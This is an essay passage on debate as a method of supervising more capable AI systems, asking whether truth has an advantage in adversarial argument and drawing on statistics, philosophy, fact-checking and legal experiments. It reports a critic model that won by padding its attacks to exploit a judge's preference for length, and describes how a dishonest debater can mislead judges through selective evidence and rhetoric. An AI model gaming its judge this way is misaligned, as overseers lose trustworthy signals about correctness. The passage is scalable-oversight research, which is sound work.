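# Whether truth has an advantage over falsehood in adversarial argument

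## What a debate is and what it assumes about lies

In AI safety, debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than whoever checks their work. Two systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who picks the winner. Each system earns its reward by winning. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the method in 2018. It resembles a trial, in which rival advocates present their cases to a jury that did not witness the events.

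Developers commonly train a language model by having people score its answers and pushing it toward answers that score well. When the raters cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible one, the model learns to sound right, whether or not it is. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and debate is one of several candidate solutions. Debate might help by adding a rival system that gains something by pointing out the model's mistakes. Whether it works depends on an old question about argument, which is whether the side with the truth has an easier time.

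### The rules of the game

The simplest version, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set it out, has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), so each simply maximises its own chance of winning.

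The judge also needs an instruction, and the suggested one is to pick whoever "said the most useful true thing". The judge has no answer key, and the verdict is the only signal the debaters get, so whether debate favors truth depends on how verdicts relate to the truth.

Debaters should also state their answers before the argument starts. This rule, called precommitment, stops them from changing their answers partway through to fit whatever has gone well so far. The two sides should be about equally strong, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues address this with self-play, where one model argues both sides and improves against itself, the way game programs learned Go. After training, a user can skip the argument and take the answer from step 2.

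People now train large models this way, with variations. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model write solutions to mathematics problems and also act as the critic attacking them, with a weaker model as judge. They polled the judge eight times per problem and split the reward by votes. If the judge accepts the solution six times out of eight, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

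Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not thought of, and now Alice is ahead. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing left that she expects to change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins. She cannot switch to Hawaii, because abandoning Alaska concedes that Bali was a good enough answer to it.

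The debate leaves out most of what could be said about the two places, such as the beaches, the price of the flight and the Alaskan summer. The full case for Bali is a large tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single branch. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) sketches another branch, in which Alice objects that Bali is too hot and Bob answers that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Alice then says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, but Bob replies that it's January, and Alice loses again, arguably by more than before.

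The reason to trust one branch is that Alice chose it. If she is good at predicting which line of attack will go best for her and still loses on the passport, she would probably have lost on the weather and everything else. This inference is only as good as her judgment, because a debater who overlooks her best argument can lose a case that she should have won.

### Four claims inside one

Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim, which they call central, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. If it doesn't, the same training produces skilled deceivers, and they concede that training a very capable AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous". Their early support was a small experiment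 with image pixels and an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check.

The claim sounds like a single statement about lying. It is really at least four statements, about different stages of an argument:

1. More evidence exists for true answers than for false ones.
2. Evidence for a true answer is cheaper to find.
3. An opponent can expose the flaw in a false argument.
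4. A judge responds more to true arguments than to false ones.

Writers emphasize different assumptions. OpenAI's 2018 public announcement, *AI safety via debate*, emphasizes the supply of evidence, arguing that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show what it is than pixels that convincingly show something else. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) emphasizes refutation that works "in the eyes of the judge", which assumes both that lies can be refuted and that the judge will find the refutations convincing.

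More evidence can exist for the truth than for a falsehood and still be harder to find, and a judge can decide wrongly even after seeing it. Suppose a tenant paid the rent one March, but the landlord disputes it. A receipt, a bank entry and a text message from the landlord saying thanks all support the tenant. The only evidence for the landlord is a reminder letter that the landlord's office sent by mistake. But the receipt and the old phone are somewhere in two hundred boxes in storage, and the bank charges for old statements, while the letter is on the landlord's desk. This makes evidence for the false answer easier to find. Even if the tenant finds the receipt and shows that the letter was an error, a judge who likes the landlord's manner can still rule for the landlord.

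Evidence can also exist but be unavailable to both sides. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, whose result nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays hidden.

Judges can see the evidence and still be swayed by something else. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models write debates about detective puzzles with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to use a rhetorical trick such as padding, needless jargon or a logical fallacy. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), although the facts of the story had not changed.

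Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the 8.6-point effect comes from tricks chosen for their promise. The padded version also included an extra supporting reason, so it changed more than style. Still, a gain of that size for whichever side uses the trick counts against the idea that judges respond to truth as such.

AI judges have a similar weakness. In Kenton and Janzer's early training runs, the critic's attacks grew longer until it won on almost every problem, whether or not it was right, because the judge favoured length. A word limit fixed this but left the critic less room to explain real errors. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections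 as claims to check. Where debate didn't help, judges tended to summarise the objection as testimony without checking it. The study covered only five pairs of models, and both conditions failed together in the two pairs where debate didn't help, so the data can't show which condition matters more.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may improve the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen those of judges below it, but presents this only as an intuition.

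### Lying and defending a false answer

The central claim uses the word "lie" in an odd way. On the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to state what one believes to be false, intending the listener to believe it. The statement may be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade turns out to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. By the same definition, someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood hasn't lied.

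In most debate experiments, the researcher takes a question with a known answer, assigns one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, and counts the second as the liar, regardless of what either debater believes. In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers instead. Irving and colleagues fixed the sides in their experiments because if the honest side beats any liar, then honesty is the winning strategy, and a system that trains long enough should learn it.

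Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that a debater who sincerely believes the wrong answer might argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one, which would remove the supposed handicap of lying. They recorded four language models' existing views on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, then had the models debate those questions. The models won more often when defending the view they already held, but when another model compared the arguments side by side, it rated those written against the debater's own view as better. None of the questions had a known answer, so the result is about sincerity and can't show that truth helps.

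Because the question is whether truth has an advantage, a debater counts as honest here if they defend the true answer and dishonest if they defend a false one, whatever they believe. A dishonest debater can do this without saying anything false, for example by showing the judge the reminder letter and not mentioning the receipt.

### Compared with what?

Researchers usually score debates by judge accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge's final answer is correct. This number means little without a comparison, and two comparisons matter most here.

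One is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. The judge hears from and can question a single adviser, who has a 50% chance of arguing for the right answer and has no opponent to reply. To keep the comparison even, Michael and colleagues let the adviser write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a similar situation, though a decent model is presumably wrong less than half the time.

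Consultancy is a weak baseline. As Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, beating it only shows that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, for example, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task they tried, but had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

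The other comparison is random selection, where the judge sees as many items of evidence as in a debate, but they are picked by chance. This removes both the opponent and the motive to persuade, whereas consultancy removes only the opponent.

A debate can beat consultancy, where a lone adviser argues for one answer, and still leave the judge less accurate than a random sample of the evidence would. Suppose most of the evidence on a question points to the truth, and a judge who sees a few random pieces of it is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that a skilled adviser convinces the judge in 90% of cases when right and 60% when wrong. If the adviser is right half the time, the judge's accuracy under consultancy is the average of 90% and 40%, or 65%. A debate that gets the judge to 72% beats consultancy but falls short of the 80% from the random sample.

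The comparison can also go the other way. If random items are nearly useless, a judge who sees them might be right only 55% of the time. If this judge is also good at spotting a bad case unaided, a lone adviser might persuade the judge in 95% of cases when the adviser is right and only 30% when the adviser is wrong, which gives the judge an average accuracy of 82.5%. If debate gives 75% accuracy, it does much better than random selection but worse than consultancy, perhaps because the second speaker mostly adds confusion.

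### What the judge lacks

Results also depend on why the judge needs help. With an information gap, the debaters can see something the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues' debaters had read a short story that the judge had not, and could reveal short quotations from it. With an ability gap, the judge sees everything the debaters see but reasons less well than they do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) created an ability gap in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by using a strong model as the debater and weaker models or non-expert people as judges. The debaters had no privileged access to the answer.

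With very capable AI, people worry about the ability gap, but the information gap is much easier to create in a laboratory. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they were replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". When debaters have a text that the judge can't read, a debate may help just by showing the judge the relevant passage, which is weak evidence of whether the judge could follow a hard argument with all the facts available.

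### Measuring the strength of evidence

"More evidence" could mean more items or stronger ones. The standard measure of strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an item is if a claim is true than if it is false. Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2021), writing on forensic evidence, argue that it is the best measure of the value of a piece of evidence.

Arbital's *Likelihood ratio* uses the example of a murder by knife with two suspects, Professor Plum and Mrs. White. If Plum is the killer, the chance that he used a knife is 25%. If White is, the chance is 5%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 25/5, or 5 in favour of Plum. A detective who began by thinking the two equally likely should now think Plum five times as likely as White. If one of them did it, the probability that it was Plum is about 83%.

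Ratios multiply when the items of evidence are independent of each other under each hypothesis. Ten items with a ratio of 1.1 each have a combined ratio of about 2.6, so the knife outweighs all ten together.

The knife can also be misleading. If White is the killer, there is still a 5% chance that she used a knife, and then a genuine clue points to Plum. A dishonest debater looks for evidence of this kind.

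## Whether true claims have more evidence to find

The evidence available before either debater starts searching, such as documents, measurements and witnesses, will include some items that favour the false claim by chance. Probability theory limits how many can favour it strongly.

### How often evidence misleads

Let H be the true claim. For any kind of item, let p be its probability if H is true and q its probability if H is false. The item then favours the falsehood by a factor of q/p. Now take any strength k, such as 20. When H is true, the chance that an item favours the falsehood by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. The proof is short:

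1. Collect every kind of item that favours the falsehood by k or more. For each of them q is at least k times p, so p is at most q/k.
2. Add these up. The sum of the p's is at most the sum of the q's divided by k.
3. The q's are probabilities of different outcomes under a single hypothesis, so they sum to at most 1.
4. The sum of the p's is the chance of drawing one of these items when H is true, and it is therefore at most 1/k.

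An item of evidence has at most a 5% chance of favouring a falsehood over the truth by a factor of 20 or more, and at most a 1% chance of favouring it by a factor of 100 or more. As the statistician Richard Royall wrote in a 1997 book, quoted in *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021), "strong evidence cannot be misleading very often". For a factor of k, the limit is 1/k. Blume and Choi (2017), in *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints*, call this the universal bound because it applies to any two hypotheses that give the data definite probabilities.

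Strong misleading evidence is often much rarer than the bound allows. For measurements that follow a bell curve, a formula in Blume and Choi's paper puts the chance of evidence that favours the wrong hypothesis by a factor of at least 20 at no more than about 0.7%. But some evidence comes close to the bound. *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (Sober and Steel, 2013) describes a hypothetical system with two states, 0 and 1. Its present state is 0 with probability 0.96 if its past state was 0, and 1 with probability 0.98 if its past state was 1. When the past state was 0, there is a 4% chance that the present state is 1, which favours the wrong past state by a factor of 0.98/0.04, or 24.5. The bound for evidence of that strength is 1/24.5, or 4.1%.

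The bound also holds when someone tries to beat it. Suppose a researcher wants to support a false hypothesis and plans to collect observations until the combined evidence favours it twentyfold. According to Blume and Choi, the researcher will fail at least 95% of the time, even with no limit on the number of observations. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) credits the result to Herbert Robbins, who published it in 1970.

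Likelihood ratios are easiest to understand as gambling, which is how *ALL-IN meta-analysis* treats them. A gambler starts with one dollar, which is multiplied by q/p after each observation. If H is true, the average multiplier is the sum of p × q/p over all kinds of item. That is the sum of the q's, which is at most 1, so the game is at best fair. The gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, because otherwise stopping there would leave them with more than a dollar on average.

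The dishonest researcher fails because every observation counts towards the total, including the unwelcome ones. A debater can leave those out.

A debater may also have several falsehoods to choose from, while the bound compares the truth with only one fixed alternative. If a murder has ten innocent suspects, the chance that the evidence favours at least one of them over the murderer by a factor of 20 could be as high as 10 × 5%, or 50%. Precommitting to a suspect doesn't prevent this if the debater has already looked through the evidence privately, but assigning the false answer at random does.

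The risk increases by less when the alternatives are close variants of each other. Blume and Choi consider a trial with 500 patients in which the researchers look at the data 450 times, each time testing the size of benefit that fits best. If the treatment does nothing, they will find twentyfold evidence for some benefit about 5.6% of the time.

### When the truth has more items and when it has more weight

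The bound limits strong evidence for the falsehood, but it doesn't guarantee any for the truth. To compare the two sides directly, we need to know more about the hypotheses. The simplest case is when they are mirror images, meaning that each item of evidence favouring one is matched by an item favouring the other, with its probabilities under the two hypotheses swapped.

Suppose a witness to a car crash names the right driver 80% of the time, whichever driver was at fault. Correct testimony is then evidence of strength 4 (80/20) for the truth, and incorrect testimony is equally strong evidence for the falsehood, but correct testimony is four times as common. The same reasoning applies whenever evidence for the truth has a mirror image that favors the falsehood equally. If an item of strength k for the truth has probability p, its mirror image has probability p/k. Evidence of exactly strength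 k is therefore k times as common on the true side, and evidence of strength k or more is at least k times as common.

The truth's advantage is therefore largest among the strongest pieces of evidence. Evidence that favors the truth by a likelihood ratio of 100 is 100 times as common as evidence that favors the falsehood by the same ratio. At a ratio of 1.1, it is only 10% more common.

Without the mirror-image assumption, the truth still has an advantage on average. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. An item's log-likelihood ratio, ln(p/q), is positive if the item favours the truth and negative if it favours the falsehood. When H is true, the average log-likelihood ratio is never negative, and it is zero only if every kind of item is equally probable under both hypotheses.

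The reason is that the average of q/p is at most 1, as in the gambling argument. For any positive x, ln(x) is at most x − 1, so the average of ln(q/p) is at most 1 − 1, or zero. The average of ln(p/q) has the opposite sign, so it is at least zero. Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

If a judge kept seeing independent items of evidence of the same kind, the combined likelihood ratio would eventually favour the truth by any desired amount. This assumes that the judge knows how probable each item is under each hypothesis, and that later items are about as informative as earlier ones. Pruss (2012) points out that if experiments become less informative fast enough, a person's beliefs may never converge on the truth. But if the person uses correct likelihoods, those beliefs cannot be certain to converge on the falsehood.

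Suppose instead that the hypotheses are not symmetrical. A drug causes a rash, and one patient in 100 gets it. If the drug were harmless, one in 1,000 would get the same rash for other reasons. A patient with the rash is evidence for the truth, with a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.001, or 10. A patient without the rash is evidence for the false claim that the drug is harmless, with a likelihood ratio of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. So 99% of patients are evidence for the false claim, but each is very weak evidence.

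Among 1,000 patients, we should expect about ten rashes. Each rash favours the truth by a factor of 10, so ten of them favour it by a factor of ten billion. The other 990 patients together favour the falsehood by a factor of nearly 8,000. The combined evidence therefore favours the truth by about 1.3 million to one, even though most of the patients are evidence for the falsehood.

If the drug is in fact harmless, the same kind of evidence looks very different:

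| Expected result in 1,000 patients | The drug causes the rash | The drug is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Items favouring the truth | 10, by a factor of 10 each | 999, by a factor of 1.009 each |
| Items favouring the falsehood | 990, by a factor of 1.009 each | 1, by a factor of 10 |
| Combined ratio in favour of the truth | about 1.3 million | about 840 |

If the drug is harmless, more items of evidence support the truth, and their total weight is greater, but the most striking single item favours the falsehood. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 patients has a rash. A dishonest debater can present that patient, while the honest debater can only point to the many patients who had no rash.

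True answers therefore have more evidence in expected total weight, but not always in number of items. This matters when evidence is selected at random. If the drug causes the rash, a random sample of 20 patients has an 82% chance of containing no rash, and such a sample favours the falsehood by a factor of about 1.2. The sample must reach 69 patients before it is more likely than not to include a rash.

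### What a large pool contains

The bound applies to each item, so the number of misleading items can grow with the pool. In a pool of 1,000 items, up to 50 on average can favour the falsehood by a factor of 20 or more, and up to ten by a factor of 100 or more. These are upper limits, and the bell-curve formula would give only about seven items of strength 20. But a dishonest debater may need only three, because if a judge treats three such items as a random and independent sample, together they favour the falsehood by 8,000 to one.

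If the hypotheses are mirror images, the honest debater has at least 20 times as many pieces of evidence this strong. That helps only if the honest debater can find them and the judge can see more than a few from each side.

Items in a real pool are rarely independent. The average of 50 misleading items in 1,000 could mean that about 50 mislead every time, or that there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 do. The second case could occur if the items were 1,000 news reports that all copied one agency story. A judge would then learn almost nothing from the number of reports, because they amount to a single item.

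### Claims that one item can settle

Some claims need only one piece of evidence. Suppose a county has 1,000 bridges, and the question is whether any of them has a cracked weld. If one does, a photograph of the crack proves it. The claim that a cracked weld exists is an existence claim. Its denial, that no bridge has a cracked weld, is a universal claim, and the same photograph refutes it.

If every bridge is sound, no single inspection can prove it. Suppose for simplicity that the county has either one cracked bridge or none, and that inspectors check the bridges in random order. If the first 500 of the 1,000 bridges are sound, the evidence favours the claim that all are sound by only 2 to 1, because a cracked bridge would have had an even chance of being among the 500 not yet checked. After 950 sound bridges the ratio is 20 to 1, and the claim is certain only once inspectors have checked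 all 1,000.

An honest debater therefore needs only one example to defend a true existence claim, but may need hundreds of inspections to defend a true universal claim. A dishonest debater who falsely alleges a crack has no real crack to show, but one who falsely denies a crack can show hundreds of bridges that really are sound.

Real finds are less decisive than the photograph of the crack. Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, describes how the Viking landers looked for microbes on Mars in 1976. The landers added a radioactively labelled nutrient to Martian soil, and the soil gave off radioactive carbon dioxide, as soil containing microbes would. Heating the soil to 160°C for three hours stopped the reaction, which also suggested life. But adding more nutrient several days later produced no new burst of gas. When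 Cleland wrote, two of the original investigators still believed they had found life, but most scientists thought a chemical in the soil was responsible.

"Mars has microbes" is an existence claim, so finding one microbe there would prove it. Detecting a gas that either microbes or soil chemistry could produce would be evidence for the claim, but not proof. Apparent counterexamples to universal claims are inconclusive for the same reason, since they too can have other explanations. Cleland notes that scientists rarely abandon a hypothesis after one failed prediction, because a faulty instrument or another mistaken assumption could explain the failure.

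### What past events leave behind

Many disputes concern a particular event in the past, such as whether the tenant paid the rent. The philosopher David Lewis (1979) argues that whatever happens leaves "widespread and varied traces", and that many separate combinations of these traces would each be enough to establish that it happened. In Lewis's example, President Nixon presses a button, which leaves fingerprints, memories, a tape recording and light waves travelling out into space. An event seldom has more than one sufficient cause, however, and Lewis calls this difference the asymmetry of overdetermination.

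If Lewis is right, many independent pieces of evidence support a true account of the past, and anyone defending a false account has to explain all of them away. Cleland illustrates this with the perfect crime. A criminal has to remove footprints, fingerprints, particles of skin and disturbed dust separately, since wiping away a fingerprint doesn't remove a footprint. Planting false evidence is also difficult, because forgery leaves traces too.

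Cleland's main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez reported that a thin layer of rock from the time of the extinction contained about ten parts per billion of iridium, compared with a normal level of about 0.3. This narrowed the plausible explanations to volcanoes and an asteroid. Geologists then found shocked quartz in the same layer, which on Earth occurs only at asteroid craters and the sites of nuclear explosions, and later found a crater of the right age and size in Mexico. Cleland argues that the case for an asteroid impact would have been excellent even without the iridium, because the layer also held tiny glass droplets, soot and gases from space. It took further evidence, from fossils, to show that the impact caused the extinction.

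Lewis's claim is about which traces exist, and much of that evidence is no use to a debater. He concedes that most traces are too small, scattered or complicated for any detective to read. For example, the light waves from Nixon's finger are on their way out of the solar system.

The philosopher Adam Elga raises a deeper objection in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00. By 8:05 there is a cooked egg, her memory of cracking it and perhaps a neighbour's videotape. Elga shows that if we shift a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 and run the laws of physics backwards, we can get a past in which nobody cracked the egg. Instead, it formed in the pan as rotten slime and became fresher over time. The traces at 8:05 are all still there, but they are misleading, so traces do not guarantee that the event occurred.

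This refutes Lewis's strict claim but makes little difference to a debate. The false traces would require an enormous number of molecules to move in a coordinated way by chance, which is so improbable that the likelihood ratio for the real event stays huge. Elga's egg is also compatible with a weaker version of the asymmetry that Cleland allows for, in which traces make an event highly probable without proving it. Human forgery is a more realistic source of false traces.

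A more practical problem is that evidence fades with time. Sober and Steel use two theorems to show that, in a broad class of processes, the information the present carries about a past state declines exponentially as that state recedes. Suppose people pass on a yes-or-no fact by word of mouth, and each retelling reverses it 10% of the time. The first retelling has a likelihood ratio of 9. After five retellings the ratio is about 2, and after ten it is about 1.2, so the evidence still favours the truth on average, but only slightly.

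Branching can make up for the loss. If ten people hear the story directly from a witness and each makes mistakes independently, their combined reports are far stronger evidence than any single report. Sober and Steel make the same point about evolution: a hundred living descendants may reveal more about a distant ancestor than about a more recent one.

We can't easily tell in advance which facts about the past are lost. The philosopher Derek Turner predicted in 2005 that scientists would probably never know the colours of dinosaurs. In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* (2015), he admits that the prediction failed. Fossil feathers turned out to contain tiny pigment structures whose shape indicates the feathers' colour, and a team reported in 2010 that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* probably had chestnut to reddish-brown stripes on its tail. Turner doesn't think this supports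 general optimism about recovering such facts, because how much a process preserves or destroys varies from case to case and has to be studied empirically.

### Falsehoods that nothing yet contradicts

If real events leave traces, the absence of traces is evidence that an event didn't happen. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the event was to leave traces. Suppose an event would have left a findable record 90% of the time. Finding none favours the view that it never happened by a factor of 10 (1/0.1). If it would have left a record only 10% of the time, the factor is about 1.1 (1/0.9). Geologists reasoned this way about the asteroid. According to Cleland, they agreed that failing to find a crater would not count heavily against an impact, because the Earth's geology might have erased the crater.

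This gives a dishonest debater a good reason to invent something that would leave few traces, or that would be too new for anyone to have recorded. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) examines how professional fact-checkers deal with such claims. One was that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Before the fact-check, no document stated that vaccine production would not kill sharks, because nobody had a reason to write one. The fact-checkers instead attacked the claim's reasoning, which assumed that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

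Glockner and colleagues examined 100 false or mostly false claims from the websites PolitiFact and Snopes, and set aside 25 that depended on things like doctored images. For the remaining 75, they recorded the main way in which the fact-checkers refuted the claim:

- In 20 cases, the fact-checkers found evidence that contradicted the claim directly.
- In 49 cases, they traced the claim to its source and showed that the source was unreliable or didn't support it.
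- In five cases, they reported that no trustworthy evidence supported the claim.
- In one case, they relied on statements from experts.

So direct evidence against the falsehood was the main way of refuting it only about a quarter of the time. The sample is small, and fact-checkers choose which claims to check, so the share could be quite different for ordinary false statements. The study's age matters less than it would for a test of AI systems, because the study looked at what evidence people found.

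Published fact-checks can make counter-evidence look more plentiful than it was when the claim first appeared. Glockner and colleagues looked at 16,244 false claims in a dataset that pairs claims with search results. For 69.7% of the claims, an automatic search found evidence that seemed to come from a fact-check or to discuss the verdict. They then read the evidence for 100 of the other claims. Only 15 had refuting evidence that didn't depend on an earlier fact-check, while 40 had supporting evidence. In 35 of those 40, the supporting evidence was misinformation. In the other five, the claim had become true after someone made it.

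For new falsehoods like these, the available items that support the claim can outnumber those that contradict it. Many of the supporting items are probably copies of the original claim or closely related to it, so they should add little weight, but a judge can discount them only by knowing where they came from.

Showing that a claim has no basis also achieves less than showing that it is false. Refuting the squalene argument removes a reason to believe the story about the sharks, so the judge returns to whatever seemed likely before hearing it. Even that requires knowing where the claim came from. A dishonest debater who cites a source gives the opponent something to check. If the debater cites nothing, the judge can only ask how much evidence the claim would have produced by now if it were true, which may be almost none on the first day.

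## How hard each side searches

A debater can only use evidence that someone has found, and finding it takes time and money. If most of the evidence favours the truth, the honest debater should find useful evidence sooner, but the dishonest debater can respond by searching for longer.

Suppose 60% of the items in a large pool favour the truth, and each debater draws items at random and keeps the helpful ones. To collect ten, the honest debater needs about 17 draws on average (10/0.6) and the dishonest debater needs 25 (10/0.4). If both stop at ten, the judge sees ten items on each side and can't tell that the dishonest debater needed 50% more draws. If both instead stop after 20 draws, the honest debater has about 12 items and the dishonest debater about eight, so the judge can see that the truth has more support.

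The gap in cost is wider if the easy finds come first. If the first draw costs $1, the second $2 and so on, 17 draws cost $153 and 25 draws cost $325. A dishonest debater with enough at stake will still pay, so whether truth keeps its advantage depends on how each side decides when to stop searching.

### Law students buying facts

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, ran a laboratory study of how hard each side searches for evidence. They wanted to test the claim, made by defenders of the adversarial legal system, that rivalry brings more of the facts to light. In an adversarial system, such as that of the United States, each side's lawyers look for evidence and present what helps their client. In an inquisitorial system, the continental European model, a state agency gathers most of the evidence and the judge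 does most of the questioning.

The researchers asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a case about a tavern fight. Two friends, Adams and Zemp, had been gambling heavily together. Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw something in his direction, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The issue was whether Adams had used more force than self-defence allows. Before the experiment, eight law students had rated how strongly each fact favoured Adams or Zemp.

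Each participant had five chances to buy facts, at a price that rose with every purchase. They paid in points, which they believed would affect their earnings. They then chose which facts to send to the judge. Half of them were partisans, who represented one of the two men and expected to earn more if he won. The other half were instructed to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The researchers told all of them which kind of opponent they faced, and fixed the share of facts favouring their side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

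The table gives the average number of facts each group bought. Each range covers the two kinds of opponent.

| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Court-serving students | Partisans |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.0 to 21.5 | 24.5 to 27.5 |
| 50% | 21.6 to 23.6 | 19.6 to 22.4 |
| 75% | 22.5 to 23.5 | 17.0 to 19.5 |

Partisans bought significantly more facts than the court-serving students only when the evidence was against them. When 50% or 75% of the evidence favored them, their averages were mostly a little lower, but not significantly. Rivalry therefore didn't make people more diligent in general. It didn't give the judge more facts either, since every type of pair sent between 18 and 20 different facts on average.

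Rivalry did change the mix of facts the judge received. Court-serving students passed on almost exactly the mix they found, while partisans left out nearly everything unfavourable to their side. When 25% of the facts favoured one side and 75% the other, two court-serving students sent the judge a mix of about 25–75, but two opposed partisans sent about 36–64. When the facts were evenly balanced, both kinds of pair sent about 50–50. A partisan facing a court-serving student shifted the mix in their own favour from any starting point, turning 50–50 into 60–40 and 75–25 into 88–12.

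The difference in how many facts each side bought accounts for nearly all of the shift from 25–75 to 36–64. If both partisans had bought the same number and sent only the favourable ones, the judge would still have seen 25–75. But the weaker side bought 27.5 facts on average and the stronger side bought 17. With a quarter of facts favouring the weaker side, it would have found about 7 favourable facts and its opponent about 13, a mix of roughly 35–65. To draw level, the weaker side would have had to buy three times as many facts as its opponent, but it bought only 1.6 times as many.

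### A hidden lead or a corrected error

If the honest side has the stronger case, this looks bad for the truth, because the dishonest side's extra effort hides part of the honest side's lead. Lind and colleagues also offer a more favourable reading. The first evidence found may be unrepresentative, and a neutral investigator who stops there passes the error on to the judge, while a partisan who is losing keeps looking. They concede in a footnote that if the first evidence was representative, the judge won't see the full strength of the better case.

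The same behaviour can have either effect. Suppose the two debaters share a first sample of eight items, then the side that is behind draws 20 more while the side that is ahead stops.

First, suppose that 60% of the pool favours the truth but only two of the eight items drawn do. A sample with two or fewer favourable items turns up about 5% of the time. The honest debater's extra draws produce about 12 more favourable items, so the judge sees about 14 items for the truth and six against it. A neutral investigator who stopped at eight would have misled the judge by reporting two for and six against.

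Now suppose 75% of the pool favours the truth, as do six of the first eight items. The dishonest debater draws 20 more and finds about five that favour the falsehood, so the judge sees seven items for the falsehood and only six for the truth. Stopping at eight would have been better in this case. The losing side's persistence should therefore be most useful when the first sample is small, because small samples are more often unrepresentative.

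The experiment can't show how often persistence corrects an error. The researchers held the favourable share at 25% throughout, so there was no unlucky first sample to correct. The results show only that people who are behind search harder, which is true on both readings.

The experiment also had no right answer. Damaška (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, made this objection to a companion experiment by the same team, in which student judges heard 50 statements about a similar fight from either two opposed advocates or one neutral presenter. Students primed to expect guilt were less likely to find the defendant guilty after hearing two advocates than after hearing the neutral presenter. Damaška pointed out that nobody had established the correct verdict, so the students who followed their bias might have been right.

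Damaška's other complaint was that the "inquisitorial" judges in that study only listened, whereas a real inquisitorial judge questions the witnesses. The search experiment didn't include such a judge either, only two attorneys told to be fair. Damaška suspected that an inquisitorial system gives the court somewhat more information in total, partly because rival parties are reluctant to share what they find, but acknowledged that this information might be less reliable. The article proposes a better test of how the two systems question witnesses, which would at least measure accuracy: film a staged crime, show the film to witnesses, and compare each procedure's findings with the film.

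Diamond and Zeisel (1977), reviewing a book that included the experiment, doubted that real lawyers would behave like the students. Each student had only one case to win or lose, whereas an overburdened public defender has many and might respond to bad early evidence by seeking a plea bargain and spending the time on a case with better prospects. If so, the defender would not make the extra effort that the experiment found in students whose early evidence was bad. Diamond and Zeisel also thought that the team's inquisitorial conditions were sometimes a parody of European courts, where opposing lawyers also propose evidence and question witnesses.

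### When rare evidence costs more

The students in the experiment may not have searched in the way that best served their interests. Economists have studied what happens when each side does search that way, given what it expects the other to do.

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, model a civil lawsuit in which both parties pay to produce statistical evidence and show some of it to a jury. The jury is biased before the trial begins and is selection-naive, meaning it treats the chosen evidence as a random sample. They find that the jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both parties produce evidence.

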